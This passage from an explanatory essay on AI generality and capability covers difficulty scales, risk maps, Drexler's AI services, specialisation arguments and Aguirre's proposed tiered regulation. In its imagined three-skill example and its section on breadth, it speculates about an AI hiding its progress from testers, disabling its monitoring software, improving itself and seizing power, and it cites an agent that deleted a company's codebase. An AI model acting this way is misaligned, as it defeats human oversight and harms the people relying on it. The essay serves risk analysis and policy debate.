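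Their broader discussion of risk doesn't depend on the grid. They think capability has a mixed effect on risk. A weak system is dangerous because it fails at its job, but people can anticipate those failures. A stronger system finds solutions with side effects that nobody foresaw. Once a system is better than people at a task, people can't fully predict what it will do, because anyone who could would be just as good at the task.

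Generality also has a mixed effect on safety. Safety guarantees take longer to build for a system that handles many tasks. But of two equally capable systems, the more general one succeeds at fewer hard tasks, which may be the dangerous ones, and its limit is easier to identify. The solid and patchy agents differ in this way.

This is an advantage only while capability stays fixed. If developers raise the solid agent's limit from 5 to 9, its generality is still infinite, and it can now do every task of difficulty 8, including the harmful one. A clear limit helps people see that a system is approaching a threshold, but it doesn't stop the system from crossing that threshold.

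As for control, Burden and Hernández-Orallo say that deliberate behaviour makes a system safer when its goals fit people's safety standards, but not necessarily when it pursues a bad goal. Control over its surroundings can also increase a system's capability by giving it new options, or reduce the freedom of others.

### Consistency is not breadth

The measure's main limitation is that it defines generality as consistency up to a certain difficulty. Burden and Hernández-Orallo acknowledge that this differs from breadth across subjects. For example, on a test made up entirely of chess problems, a program that solved every problem up to some difficulty and none beyond it would have infinite generality.

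Adding subjects to the test helps less than one might expect. Take ten subjects with difficulties from 0 to 10, and a specialist that is perfect at one subject and hopeless at the other nine. Its curve is flat at 10%, so its capability is 1, its spread is 3 and its generality is 0.33. A system that is perfect at five of the ten has the same curve as the patchy agent, with a generality of 0.2. The specialist therefore gets the higher generality score, because its results are more even. The normalised score doesn't fix this, since it gives both systems 0. The extra breadth shows up only in capability, which is 5 instead of 1.

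Results also depend on how researchers define difficulty. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues tested this with 419 programs that sort 150 iris flowers into three species by the size of their petals and sepals. Under one definition, a flower is hard if many of the ten most similar flowers belong to other species. The most capable program was then a neural network, and more capable programs tended to be less general, with a correlation of −0.32 between capability and generality. Under another definition, difficulty is the number of tests a decision tree applies before it classifies the flower. The most capable program was then a linear discriminant, a much simpler method, and the correlation was +0.11. The Legg-Hutter score has a similar weakness, since it depends on the choice of programming language.

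Difficulty in the grid world is defined so that a random walker succeeds with probability 1 − h on a grid of difficulty h. If there are grids of every difficulty from 0 to 1, the walker's curve is a straight line and its capability is half the maximum, though Burden and Hernández-Orallo describe it as low.

Choosing a scale of difficulty is even harder for AI, because tasks that are hard for people can be easy for machines and vice versa. A chatbot that solves olympiad problems but fails at children's puzzles would look inconsistent on a scale based on what is hard for people, but might look consistent on one based on what is hard for machines.

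### Chollet's measure of learning

A characteristic curve shows what a system can do, but not how it gained that ability. Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, argues that intelligence concerns how a system gains its abilities. Developers can give a system almost any level of skill by building in knowledge or supplying enough training data. Playing chess well is a sign of general ability in a person, who had to learn the game, but a chess program's skill may reflect only the intelligence of its programmers.

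Chollet defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. The definition accounts for the range of tasks, how much they differ from what the system has already seen, how much knowledge it started with and how much experience it needed. To test this, Chollet created the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a benchmark designed to assume only knowledge close to what people are born with.

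Suppose two translation programs have identical curves, but one learned from a billion sentences and the other from a thousand. They have the same capability and generality, yet Chollet would rate the second as far more intelligent, other things being equal. Both kinds of measure are useful for safety. The curve shows whether a system can do something dangerous today, while learning efficiency affects how soon it could learn a dangerous skill it lacked when researchers tested it.

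Hernández-Orallo and colleagues think their curves could also measure learning if the tasks involved acquiring a skill. Difficulty would then depend on how much practice and help the system got, and on which skills it already had. They describe this as a research programme for years to come. *On the Measure of a Model* (2025) differs from Chollet in arguing that generality is a sufficient basis for evaluating language models, without any appeal to intelligence.

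### Difficulty scales for language models

Hernández-Orallo and several of the same colleagues have since applied characteristic curves to language models. *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2026) replaced the single difficulty scale with 18. Eleven cover general abilities such as logical reasoning, five cover areas of knowledge, and two cover how unusual a question is and how long it takes.

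Each scale has levels from 0 to 5+, and each step up should reduce the number of people who can answer correctly to about a tenth. Roughly one person in 100 could answer a level 3 question, and one in 10,000 a level 5 question. The researchers have not yet calibrated this rule of thumb on real populations. It also makes the definition of difficulty depend on human ability again.

GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, rated 16,108 questions from 20 existing benchmarks on all 18 scales. On a sample of questions, its ratings agreed well with a consensus among five of the researchers. The team then gave the questions to 15 language models. To draw a model's curve for one ability, they used only questions that demanded at least as much of that ability as of any other. The area under the curve is the model's ability score, which is also the level at which the model gets about half the questions right.

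In the preprint of the study, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) show why this is better than an average. Meta's Llama-3.1-405B answered 62% of the natural science questions correctly and had an ability score of 4.3. Adding 500 copies of each of the hardest questions would lower its accuracy to below 40% but leave its ability score at 4.3.

The scales also help to explain why researchers disagree about whether language models can reason. A small reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek scored 90.5% on one mathematics benchmark and 13.3% on another. Its ability scores in three kinds of reasoning were between 4.2 and 4.5. Typical questions on the first benchmark needed levels between 0 and 2, while those on the second needed about 4 and sometimes 5.

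Larger models tended to have higher scores for knowledge. Models that reason step by step before answering had higher scores for logic, mathematics, and understanding what people believe and intend. Making models bigger therefore improves different abilities than training them to reason does, and a graph with only one axis for capability doesn't show this difference.

Zhou and colleagues summarise each curve by its area, not its spread, so they separate abilities from one another but don't score generality in the 2021 sense. The slopes still give some idea of generality. The curves for attention are steep, so difficulty predicts success well, while those for social science knowledge are much flatter. However, the researchers fitted a smooth S-shaped curve to each set of results, which can hide pockets of unexpected failure. The 2021 paper avoided fitted curves because real curves are rarely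 so regular.

A good test of the scales is whether they predict results on new questions. Zhou and colleagues trained a simple program to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly, based on the question's 18 ratings and how easy the answer was to guess. Given one question that a model got right and one that it got wrong, the program correctly identified which was which about 84% of the time. This fell to 81% for kinds of task that were not in its training data and 75% for entirely new benchmarks. Random guessing would give 50%, as would using only the model's average score.

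The scales don't yet cover the abilities that matter most for dangerous thresholds. All the questions are text with a definite answer, and none requires a system to break into a network or carry out a plan over several weeks. The battery also has few questions at level 5 or above, and OpenAI's o1, the strongest of the 15 models, already answered 84% of the questions correctly. The ADeLe Team says that much more powerful models and agents have appeared since it developed the scales in early 2025. It still prefers fixed scales to composite indices, whose values can change when new models or benchmarks are added.

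*Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) includes planning among the eight abilities it measures. The profiles of the tested systems had broadly the same shape but different overall levels, with two of Google's Gemini 3 models highest. Language and factual memory were among the strongest abilities, and planning was among the weakest. If that pattern holds as models improve, planning will keep improving but will be one of the last abilities to reach any given level.

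## A risk map with capability on one axis and breadth on the other

If planning is among the last abilities to reach a given level, harms that require planning will arrive later than a model's average score suggests, and harms that don't may arrive earlier. A risk map can show this by plotting AI systems with capability on the horizontal axis and breadth on the vertical axis, then marking where each kind of harm becomes possible. AlphaFold is at the bottom right. The 2023 version of ChatGPT is much higher but well to the left.

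Definitions of powerful AI also cover regions of the map, and the regions are far apart. The table gives rough positions for five definitions that Sarma and colleagues discuss.

| Definition | What it requires | Rough position |
|---|---|---|
| High-level machine intelligence (one version) | Does most human professions at least as well as a typical person | Middle, fairly high |
| High-level machine intelligence (another version) | Outperforms people at every task | Far right, at the top |
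| Top-human-expert-dominating AI | Matches or beats the best professionals at virtually all cognitive tasks | Far right, near the top |
| Automated AI research | Does all or nearly all the work of developing AI | Right, fairly low |
| Transformative AI | Changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution | Wherever systems have that effect |

Two forecasters can both predict "high-level machine intelligence" and mean systems in different parts of the map. Transformative AI has no fixed position on it because the term is defined by effects. A fairly narrow system would qualify if it sped up science enough, while a broad one that nobody used would not. The choice of definition affects policy. Sarma and colleagues mention war games from 2024 in which participants' recommendations varied dramatically with how they defined AGI and how much time they thought they had.

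### Choosing which skills to count

A map of every human task includes many skills that have little to do with danger. *Superintelligence Strategy* notes that an AI could be a national security concern and still fall short of AGI because it can't fold clothes or drive a car.

A more useful map would use the narrowest set of skills for which risk grows roughly in proportion to ability. One axis would show a system's average ability across that set, and the other would show how much of the set it covers. One plausible candidate is all the skills needed for AI research and development, or perhaps only the engineering skills. The other is technical skill combined with long-term planning.

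The research set leaves out virology, and the planning set covers it only if "technical skill" includes laboratory science. A system could therefore become expert at helping someone design a pathogen without moving on the map. But if hacking, virology and research were combined into a single score, a government couldn't tell from it which response it needed. *Superintelligence Strategy* proposes keeping AI chips and model weights away from terrorists, but it relies on threats of sabotage between states to deter a reckless race to automate AI research. A government probably needs a separate map for each harm.

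Even for one harm, it is debatable which skills a system would need to cause it. A system with superhuman coding skill could work on its own successor, but it would probably also need roughly human-level planning to see the project through and enough skill at deception to stop people from interfering. Those three skills are still a small part of what people can do.

Once someone has chosen a set of skills, they can plot risk against progress on those skills. Benchmark scores are a poor measure of progress, partly because companies train their models to do well on them. Real achievements, such as finishing a week-long software project or running a research programme, are better milestones, but it is hard to decide how far apart to place them on the axis. A system that can do 90% of the steps in a research project might be close to the research milestone, or it might be years away because the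 remaining steps require ideas it can't produce. It is also unclear which milestones matter and how much the risk rises between them.

AI's effects on the world have fewer reliable early signs than its capabilities do, and they depend on much besides AI. Sarma and colleagues separate three events: a capability first exists, then people deploy it widely, then it changes society. Factories took two to four decades to get the full productivity gains from electricity, whereas ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months. Sarma and colleagues advise basing safety measures on the first event, because a dangerous capability can matter before many people use it, while labour policy can wait for economic effects.

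### Skills that people expected to arrive together

In *Where AGI timelines go wrong*, a 2026 podcast interview from 80,000 Hours, Toby Ord of Oxford University's AI Governance Initiative says that AI can prove new mathematical results at an expert level but can't run a café at a profit. People used to assume that a system that could do the first could also do the second.

Inferring general ability from skill at one task is an old mistake. Some researchers once called chess "AI-complete", meaning that a machine able to master it could do everything. Machines then mastered chess, and later Go, without learning to speak English. Later machines became fluent in English but still lacked other abilities.

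Ord attributes much of the recent unevenness to training. A developer can have a model attempt a mathematics or programming problem many times, check the answers automatically and reinforce whatever worked. A café's profit is also measurable, but a model might have to run 100,000 unprofitable cafés to learn from it. This suggests that models will keep gaining skills separately for as long as the most effective training works only on tasks with easily checked answers.

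AI systems' abilities may not stay uneven for long. Wiblin suggests that superhuman ability at tidy tasks could carry over to messy ones, or that companies could pay large numbers of people to grade a model's work on long projects. Either would improve the systems' weakest skills.

If AI systems do gain skills at different times, reaching AGI is a poor trigger for safety measures. Sarma and colleagues say that dangerous capabilities, such as those in cyber security, biological research and persuasion, may come before AGI, however AGI is defined. They note that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind already tie extra safety measures to specific capabilities. Language models drafted most of their review and people checked it, so it is better evidence of how the field thinks than of when these capabilities will arrive.

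*Superintelligence Strategy* argues for watching specific skills, and gives the example that models in 2024 could solve complex physics problems but couldn't reliably count the letter "r" in "strawberry". This example doesn't show how much AI systems' abilities will differ from one dangerous skill to another.

### Three skills on an even path and an uneven one

An imaginary example shows how much the gaps could matter. Suppose that coding, planning and deception are the only relevant skills, that each improves by 20 points a year, and that each becomes dangerous at 100. On the even path, all three start at 40. On the uneven path, coding starts at 70, planning at 40 and deception at 10.

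| Year | Even path: each skill | Uneven path: coding | Uneven path: planning | Uneven path: deception | Average on either path |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 70 | 40 | 10 | 40 |
| 1.5 | 70 | 100 | 70 | 40 | 70 |
| 3 | 100 | 130 | 100 | 70 | 100 |
| 4.5 | 130 | 160 | 130 | 100 | 130 |

The two paths always have the same average, but harms become possible at different times.

| Skills the harm requires | Even path | Uneven path |
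|---|---|---|
| Coding | Year 3 | Year 1.5 |
| Deception | Year 3 | Year 4.5 |
| Coding and planning | Year 3 | Year 3 |
| All three | Year 3 | Year 4.5 |

Each harm arrives when AI acquires the last skill that harm requires, so uneven skills bring some harms forward and delay others. If coding started ten points higher and deception ten points lower, the coding harm would arrive six months earlier and the harm that requires all three skills would arrive six months later. The average would still reach 100 in year 3.

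If a government waits for the average to reach 100, then on the uneven path it acts eighteen months too late to prevent the coding harm and eighteen months before the combined harm becomes possible. Lowering the alarm to 70 gives eighteen months' notice of both harms on the even path, but on the uneven path it still gives no notice of the coding harm and gives three years' notice of the combined one. A government would do better to track coding for the coding harm and the weakest of the three skills for the combined harm.

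The jaggedness index, the standard deviation of a system's scores, wouldn't help either. It stays at zero on the even path and at about 24 on the uneven one, so an alarm that responds to large changes in the index would never go off.

If breadth is the number of skills that have reached 100, the even path jumps from zero to three in year 3, while the uneven path gains one skill every eighteen months. The breadth axis therefore distinguishes the two paths starting in year 1.5, when both average 70. But the map doesn't show which skills have reached 100, so it would look the same if coding and deception swapped places.

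Real tests usually have a maximum score. If the maximum were 100, the uneven path's average would rise by 20 points a year at first, then by about 13, then by about 7. Progress would seem to slow just before the system could combine all three skills, even though each skill was still improving at its original speed.

The uneven path gives warnings in stages. People have three years between the first coding harm and the combined one to improve defences or pass laws. The even path has three years without harm, after which every harm becomes possible at once. It is safer than the uneven path for those three years and more dangerous for the next eighteen months.

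Ord told 80,000 Hours that intermediate stages let people learn from smaller harms, as when muskets came before machine guns and slow cars before fast ones. But learning takes time. If every skill improved five times faster, the three-year gap would shrink to about seven months, less time than many laws take to pass.

Staged warnings can also mislead. A coding disaster would draw attention to coding, and a society that coped with it might become too confident about other capabilities. The order also matters, because if deception reached 100 first, the system might be able to hide its progress in coding and planning from the people testing it.

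The example is least realistic in assuming that the danger level is known. If the true level were 140, every date would be two years later. Ord raises this problem about one of the best-known measures of AI progress. The evaluation group METR measures the length of tasks that AI can complete half the time, based on how many hours they take a human. Ord says that even if the trend continued perfectly, nobody knows what task length would correspond to AGI or to AI that transforms the world. It might be a working day, a working week or something much longer.

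### When a strong skill makes up for a weak one

The combined harm arrives late on the uneven path because it requires deception, which develops late. It could arrive earlier if extra coding ability can compensate for missing planning or deception. Suppose each coding point above 100 makes up for a certain number of missing points in those abilities.

| Value of each extra coding point | Combined harm on the even path | Combined harm on the uneven path |
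|---|---|---|
| 0 | Year 3 | Year 4.5 |
| 0.5 | Year 3 | Year 3.5 |
| 1 | Year 3 | Year 3 |
| 2 | Year 3 | About year 2.6 |

At a value of 0.5, for example, coding reaches 140 in year 3.5. The 40 points above 100 count as 20, which makes up for deception being 20 points short at 80. At a value of 1, the uneven path is no longer safer than the even path for the combined harm. Above 1, it is more dangerous for both the coding harm and the combined harm.

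Whether real skills work like this probably depends on which two are being compared. A good programmer can write software that keeps track of a long plan, so coding skill can partly replace planning skill. Coding skill doesn't make a system's lies more convincing, but a system that could use it to switch off the software monitoring it might have less need to lie.

A strong skill could instead make the weak ones improve faster. In the 1960s the mathematician I. J. Good imagined an "ultraintelligent" machine that was better than people at everything, including building its own successor. Ord told 80,000 Hours that, around 2000, Eliezer Yudkowsky suggested a system might only need to be good at improving its own code and could acquire its other abilities afterwards. Suppose that planning and deception begin to improve twice as fast once coding reaches 100. Deception then reaches 100 in year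 3 instead of year 4.5, or in year 2.5 if the two skills improve three times as fast.

AI research is an especially important skill to consider tracking because it could change when AI systems acquire all the other skills, whereas most skills affect only the harms that require them.

### Which changes come first

Forethought's *The first type of transformative AI?* (2025) asks about the order of AI's effects on the world, and describes three possible paths.

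- **A silent intelligence explosion.** AI has modest effects until a breakthrough sets off very rapid progress, and superintelligence arrives in a world much like today's.
- **A turbocharged economy.** AI does increasingly ambitious work and speeds up growth and research. Many people lose their jobs, and society learns by trial and error to handle systems at roughly human level before an intelligence explosion begins.
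- **Epistemics first.** AI becomes part of how people find information, make decisions and coordinate. This could leave them much better informed, or it could mislead them on a large scale.

The silent path resembles the even path in the three-skill example, because the large changes come close together and with little warning. On the other two paths, the changes come in stages. The comparison is only loose, because Forethought orders changes in society rather than the arrival of skills, and skills take different amounts of time to spread. If coding arrives in year 1.5 but takes four years to change society, and planning arrives in year 3 but takes one, the changes from planning come in year 4, before those from coding in year 5.5.

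Knowing the order would change what people should do now. On the silent path, Forethought would prioritize preparing to automate safety research, and perhaps coordinating a slowdown. On the economic path, it would work on legal rules for human-level AI agents and on keeping power balanced. If information systems change first, it would look for ways to measure how trustworthy AI tools are.

Forethought also thinks people could influence the order by speeding up some technologies and slowing others. On the map, this could mean pushing useful narrow systems further to the right, which might help people manage broader ones later. In the three-skill example, slowing coding to 10 points a year would delay the coding harm from year 1.5 to year 3. It wouldn't delay the combined harm, because the timing of that harm would still depend on deception. To delay a particular harm, people would have to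 slow a skill that limits how soon it can occur.

### The case for watching breadth

Some people would object that focusing on separate skills misses the main danger, which is a system broad enough to combine dangerous skills and act against everyone. Criminals could use a system that could hack but not plan. To take power from people, though, a system would have to do many things well, such as acquiring resources, recruiting help and responding to opponents looking for its weaknesses.

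Counting the possible combinations of skills gives this view some support. Three skills can form seven combinations, including each skill alone. On the uneven path, only three are available before the system gains the last skill, deception, which adds the other four. With ten skills, the first nine give 511 combinations and the tenth adds another 512. Most combinations are probably harmless or useless, but if even a small share are dangerous, the last few skills could increase the risk more than all the earlier ones did.

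Ord argues that a very intelligent system might still lack experience. He compares a superintelligence fresh from a data centre to the most promising graduate anyone has ever met, who would still be applying for entry-level jobs. To run a large company, the system would also need relationships, trust and knowledge of that company's culture. Ord guesses that gaining the experience for senior work could take six months to 20 years, depending on the job. Seizing power might require similar experience, though a system could get some of it by persuading experienced people to help.

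Physical and economic limits also matter. *Superintelligence Strategy* says that even if a superintelligence designed a complete missile defence, how quickly a country could build it might depend on its existing factories. The paper also says that if important bottlenecks remain, people with the abilities AI lacks may receive most of the gains from automation. If AI is general enough to remove those bottlenecks, most of the gains could go to data centre owners instead. Breadth therefore affects who holds power even when AI does exactly what its owners want.

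Forethought considers two reasons to concentrate on AGI and ignore the changes before it, and finds neither very convincing. The first is that progress to AGI may be too fast for earlier systems to change much. The second is that work on the silent path may be unusually valuable because few other people would be paying attention. Forethought thinks current AI is already close to the kinds that could cause large changes, and that technology rarely advances in big jumps. It accepts that focusing on the silent path isn't clearly wrong, but suspects that this path gets too much attention because it is easier to picture than a world that AI has already transformed.

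The argument that an AI needs broad abilities to be dangerous is strong for a takeover by an AI acting alone, but much weaker for misuse, where people supply the missing skills. It also doesn't establish how much breadth a takeover needs. A system with superhuman coding, planning and deception that couldn't run a café would rank near the bottom if breadth were measured across all human tasks, but at the top if it were measured across only those three skills.

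## Superhuman in one field: specialised systems and proposals to stop there

If an AI would need many skills to take power from people, developers could avoid that danger by building systems with only one skill each. Such a system could still be far better at its task than any person. DeepMind has built several. Some researchers want developers to keep building specialised systems and stop short of a fully general one. Others prefer specialised systems because they expect them to work better.

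### What AlphaGo, AlphaZero and AlphaFold learned

DeepMind first trained AlphaGo to imitate strong human Go players by predicting their moves in about 30 million positions from their games, and then had it play against versions of itself. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, by four games to one.

AlphaZero, which followed in late 2017, started with the rules and random moves and learned entirely by playing against itself. After about four hours of training on thousands of specialised chips, it was better at chess than Stockfish, a conventional program that was already far stronger than any person. In a later match of 1,000 games against Stockfish, it won 155, lost 6 and drew the rest.

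Self-play does not work for predicting protein structures, so DeepMind trained AlphaFold on about 170,000 structures that biologists had determined in laboratories over several decades. In a 2020 competition to predict unpublished structures, its median score was 92.4 out of 100, where a score of about 90 is roughly as accurate as a laboratory measurement. Biologists could take months or years to determine a structure by experiment.

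Very little carried over from one task to the next, so the range of tasks grew only because people kept building or training new systems. DeepMind trained a separate AlphaZero network from scratch for each of three games, although people often describe AlphaZero as one program that plays all three. The chess network, for example, couldn't play shogi. The same training method worked for each game, but for proteins the developers had to design a new kind of network and find a new source of data.

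### Drexler's AI services

Eric Drexler, an engineer known for early work on nanotechnology, thought that AI could eventually cover nearly every task in this piecemeal way. His *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) describes AI systems as services, and many of its examples are bounded tasks that end when the system delivers a result. One example is translation. A superb translation system might need deep knowledge of psychology, history and chemistry, but it would use that knowledge only to translate, without making any plans to change the world.

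A large enough collection of services could do almost anything people asked. To design a bridge, for example, one service might interpret the request, another calculate the loads and another estimate the cost, while a coordinating service passed work between them. Drexler calls the full collection, which includes services that develop new services, comprehensive AI services (CAIS). If 1,000 services each covered a different 0.1% of tasks, none would be general, but together they would cover every task. On the risk map, each service would be at the bottom right and the collection at the top right.

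Drexler argues that AI can improve itself without a general agent that repeatedly rewrites its own code and gets better at doing so, which is the usual story of runaway progress. As AI advances, it will gradually take over more human tasks, including those that remain in AI research, and each research task it takes over speeds up work on the rest. By 2017 researchers already had programs that searched for better network designs and training algorithms, although people still had to decide where the programs should search. The improvement would happen across a whole field, much as better machine tools help people make better machine tools.

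He also expects automated research to arrive before any self-rewriting agent, because any technique that would let an agent improve itself could first speed up ordinary research, and building the agent would take extra work. He doesn't see what customers would gain from an unstable system if stable ones could do the same jobs. He doesn't think fast research requires loose oversight either, because searching for better algorithms doesn't require acting on the outside world, and people could test each product before releasing it.

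### Objections to the services model

In *Comments on CAIS*, Ngo (2019) agreed with Drexler that AI services would become superhuman in many ways before any single system did. But he thought Drexler underestimated how far the services would merge into something like one agent with its own goals. He thought Drexler's model might be a poor guide to the years when AI became truly dangerous, even if it described the early years of advanced AI well.

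This would probably happen in the coordinating service. If a person asks for a bridge and approves each stage, the collection is a set of tools. But if someone tells the coordinator to maximise a company's profits for ten years and lets it use any service, the collection becomes a broad, autonomous system, even though the service that calculates loads is as narrow as before. Drexler acknowledges the need to study how to stop services from behaving like an agent when they work together.

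Some tasks are also hard to turn into services. One example is forecasting how a new technology will change society, because a system would have few past cases to learn from and the next technology may not resemble any of them. A general reasoner might manage it, but anyone who had one could use it in place of many narrow services. A defender of the services model could reply that AI has kept spreading to more complex tasks, and that nobody needs to know in advance how it will manage the next one. That reply seems reasonable for most tasks, but weak for tasks with almost no data.

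Competition is another problem. An agent that chose its own experiments and improved its own thinking might outperform a set of services that had to wait for people to approve each step. Separate services could make the same improvements, but a company or army in a hurry would have a strong reason to remove people from the process.

Developments since 2019 partly support Drexler's model. A single language model can now translate, write code and summarise contracts, so one system has much of the breadth that he expected from a collection of specialised systems. His separation of learning from use has held up better, because developers generally train a model and then release a fixed version.

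### The argument that specialists perform better

Drexler prefers bounded services largely because he thinks they are safer and easier to engineer. In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026), Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, including the neural network pioneer Yann LeCun, argue for specialisation because they think it gives better results.

They start by arguing that human intelligence is not general. Magnus Carlsen may be the best human chess player ever, but computers beat him easily, so they consider him good only compared with other humans, who are bad at chess. In their view, people feel general because they don't notice the tasks they can't do.

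Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk objected that this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. They argued that no brain does everything well, but that with enough time, memory and data a brain could learn anything a computer can compute. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that real brains have limited time and memory, so they can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems. That is true, but most possible problems have no bearing on whether an AI is dangerous. Humans are fairly general across the things that people and institutions actually do, and an AI with the same range could be dangerous.

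The mathematical part of the argument uses the "No Free Lunch" theorem, by which no learning method beats the others when averaged over all possible problems. Suppose a program sees the first two digits of a three-digit string of 0s and 1s and has to guess the third. If all eight strings are equally likely, every rule for guessing is right half the time. The rule "repeat the second digit" does better only if strings whose last two digits match, such as 011 and 100, are more common than the rest. A method therefore has to suit its problems, and Goldfeder and colleagues conclude that a system focused on one field will usually beat one that spreads its resources over many.

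They give AlphaFold as their main example. They doubt that a system that also had to fold laundry could predict protein structures as well, unless it had separate parts for the two jobs. They accept that more computing power tends to beat hand-built expertise, so developers may need to know less and less about proteins. But they think a system will still predict protein structures better if it focuses on them.

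The theorem doesn't show how much of a disadvantage breadth is in practice, because real tasks have a lot in common. Suppose each of ten tasks takes 100 units of training, and 80 of those units teach skills that all ten need, such as reading. Training ten specialists separately takes 1,000 units, while training one system to do all ten takes 80 + 10 × 20 = 280. If the tasks share nothing, both approaches take 1,000 units, and the single system may do worse because learning one task can interfere with learning another. Proteins and laundry probably share almost nothing, but translation and contract law have more in common. Drexler's translator is a specialist that benefits from general knowledge, since it needs to know about chemistry.

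Goldfeder and colleagues also count a large model as specialised if it sends different inputs to different parts of itself. This makes their position easier to defend but less relevant to safety. If a single product can design a virus, write malicious software and plan for months, it hardly matters for safety whether it uses the same part of the network for each task.

The goal they propose, superhuman adaptable intelligence, is a system that can learn to outperform people at anything people can do, and can also learn useful tasks that people can't do, so it isn't a stopping point either. Like Chollet, they would measure progress by how quickly a system learns new skills, and a fast enough learner could soon learn a dangerous one.

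### Aguirre's three properties

*Keep the Future Human*, an essay by the physicist Anthony Aguirre, proposes that governments restrict AI systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence. Aguirre considers these the most dangerous kind, and would leave companies free to build many others.

He defines each property loosely. A system has strong autonomy if it can carry out long, complex tasks in the real world without much supervision, or if someone could easily modify it to do so. It has strong generality if it does many things that nobody specifically trained it for and can learn new ones. It has strong intelligence if it matches human experts at the tasks it does best, though a general system must do so across a broad range of tasks. The rules get stricter as a system gains more of these properties. The examples below follow from his definitions, except for the car, which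 is hypothetical.

| Tier | System | Example | Before training | Before release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Weak in all three | Siri | No requirements | No requirements |
| 1 | Strong in one | AlphaFold, GPT-4 | No requirements | Depends on the risk and use |
| 2 | Strong in two | A car that drives better than any person | Registration | Evidence that the risk of major harm is low, plus independent audits |
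| 3 | Strong in all three | None in early 2025 | Official approval of a safety plan | Guaranteed limits on risk, and an off switch that nobody can remove |
| 4 | Over either computing limit | None in early 2025 | Banned | Banned |

The bans in tier 4 would last until countries agreed to raise the limits. Aguirre would also make developers of tier 3 systems strictly liable, so they would have to pay for any harm their systems caused even if nobody could prove carelessness. A developer could avoid this liability by showing that its system was weak, narrow or passive. To count as passive, a system would have to be nearly incapable of acting alone even after modest changes, because programmers can often turn a chatbot into an agent by adding software around it.

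Aguirre includes limits on computing power because they are easier to check than a definition of AGI. One limit caps the total computation behind any output at 10<sup>27</sup> operations (single additions or multiplications). The total includes the training of any other model that supplied training data, so a company couldn't get around the limit by copying a large model's abilities into a small one. When he published his essay in March 2025, leading models had used about 10<sup>25</sup> to 10<sup>26</sup> operations, which left room for models trained with 10 to 100 times as much.

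The other limit is 10<sup>20</sup> operations per second for a connected system. He roughly estimates that a model like GPT-4 needs 10<sup>15</sup> to 10<sup>16</sup> operations per second to produce text as fast as a person thinks, so the limit would allow 10,000 to 100,000 copies to work together at that speed. This restricts one possible route to superintelligence, a huge team of cooperating AI agents. OpenAI's o3, which reasons at length, probably needed about 10<sup>20</sup> operations per second to solve a set of visual puzzles as fast as people do, so a single copy would have reached the limit.

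Enforcement would rely on the few companies that make advanced AI chips. They could design chips that stop working unless a regulator keeps renewing a licence, or that connect only to approved chips.

Better algorithms would weaken any fixed limit on computing power. Aguirre cites a study in which the computing power needed for a given level of image recognition fell by a factor of 2.5 each year. If the same applied to the most capable AI systems, 10<sup>27</sup> operations would achieve what had taken nearly 10<sup>29</sup> five years earlier. He acknowledges that a limit would not be useful for long at that rate, and proposes an international agency that could lower it.

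### Taking away one of the three

More than 100 researchers, company staff and officials from 13 countries met in Singapore in May 2026 to agree on priorities for AI safety research, and they adopted the same three properties: autonomy, generality and intelligence. Their examples include a robotic lawn mower, which is autonomous but neither general nor intelligent, and a future self-driving car that outperforms every human driver. The car would be both autonomous and intelligent, but they consider the risk of losing control of it negligible because it could do little besides drive.

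The group recommends research on limiting autonomy, generality and intelligence. Developers can limit an agent's autonomy by restricting what it can affect, which might have prevented an AI agent from deleting a software company's entire codebase in July 2025. They can limit generality by making a model "unlearn" dangerous subjects, and limit intelligence by using weaker models for simple jobs.

Unlearning is a fragile way to make a general model narrower. Even the best methods designed to resist tampering have withstood only a few hundred steps of retraining to restore the lost ability. Leaving dangerous material out of the training data works better. In one experiment, a model trained without text on biological hazards was more than ten times as resistant to relearning the subject as models treated after training. AlphaFold is more reliably narrow than either kind of model because it only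 ever learned to predict protein structures.

### Which thresholds narrow systems avoid

This path avoids the thresholds that require one system to combine many skills, as long as every system stays narrow and nobody links them into an autonomous whole. A program that only writes code can't also deceive its developers and plan a takeover. In the three-skill example, the harm from coding would still occur, but the harm that requires combining the skills wouldn't.

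The path doesn't avoid thresholds that require only one skill, because people can supply the rest. An AI that was expert in virology and nothing else would belong in Aguirre's tier 1, along with AlphaFold, even though that expertise might be all a terrorist group with a laboratory needed. Aguirre says in a note that such a system should probably be in a higher tier even if it is narrow and passive. The self-driving car is in tier 2, with stricter rules than the virology system, although it is far less likely to cause a catastrophe. The number of properties a system has is a reasonable guide to the risk of losing control of it, but a poor guide to the risk of misuse.

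Narrow systems could also reach the threshold of automating AI research, if Drexler is right that this needs no general agent. He warns that people could then use AI services to develop dangerous general agents. A world that had built only specialised systems might therefore be able to build a general one quickly, and would need some reason other than technical difficulty to hold back.

Very capable narrow systems might also help people manage broader ones later, whereas general models that are worse than people at most things do little to protect anyone. Aguirre hopes, for instance, that AI tools for mathematical proof could help show that a program will always let a person shut it down. Drexler thinks AI security services could safely contain general agents, even superintelligent ones. Such protective systems would work only if people built them before the broader systems and then used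 them. Some of the same skills, such as finding flaws in software, would also help attackers.

It may be hard to stay on this path. Aguirre notes that pushing hard on any one of the three properties tends to raise the others. For example, it may be difficult to build a very capable general system that nobody could easily make autonomous. Companies also have a strong incentive to combine all three, since a system that could replace workers in most jobs would give its owner a share of the roughly $100 trillion that the world economy produces each year. General models have also begun to match specialised systems at some of their own tasks, including proving new mathematical results.

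The cost of running large models pushes companies towards smaller, more specialised ones. But companies often make these by distillation, which means training a small model on the outputs of a large one. Someone has to build the large general model first, so even a market of specialised models could depend on the general models they were supposed to make unnecessary.

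## Large language models: broad first, then deeper and uneven

The general models that companies distil into smaller ones could do many kinds of task before they could do any of them very well. Accounts of these models usually start with OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020. It was trained by repeating one exercise over hundreds of billions of words from the web and books. The model took a passage and gave a probability to every word or word fragment that might come next. A training program then adjusted the model's internal numbers to make the correct one slightly more probable.

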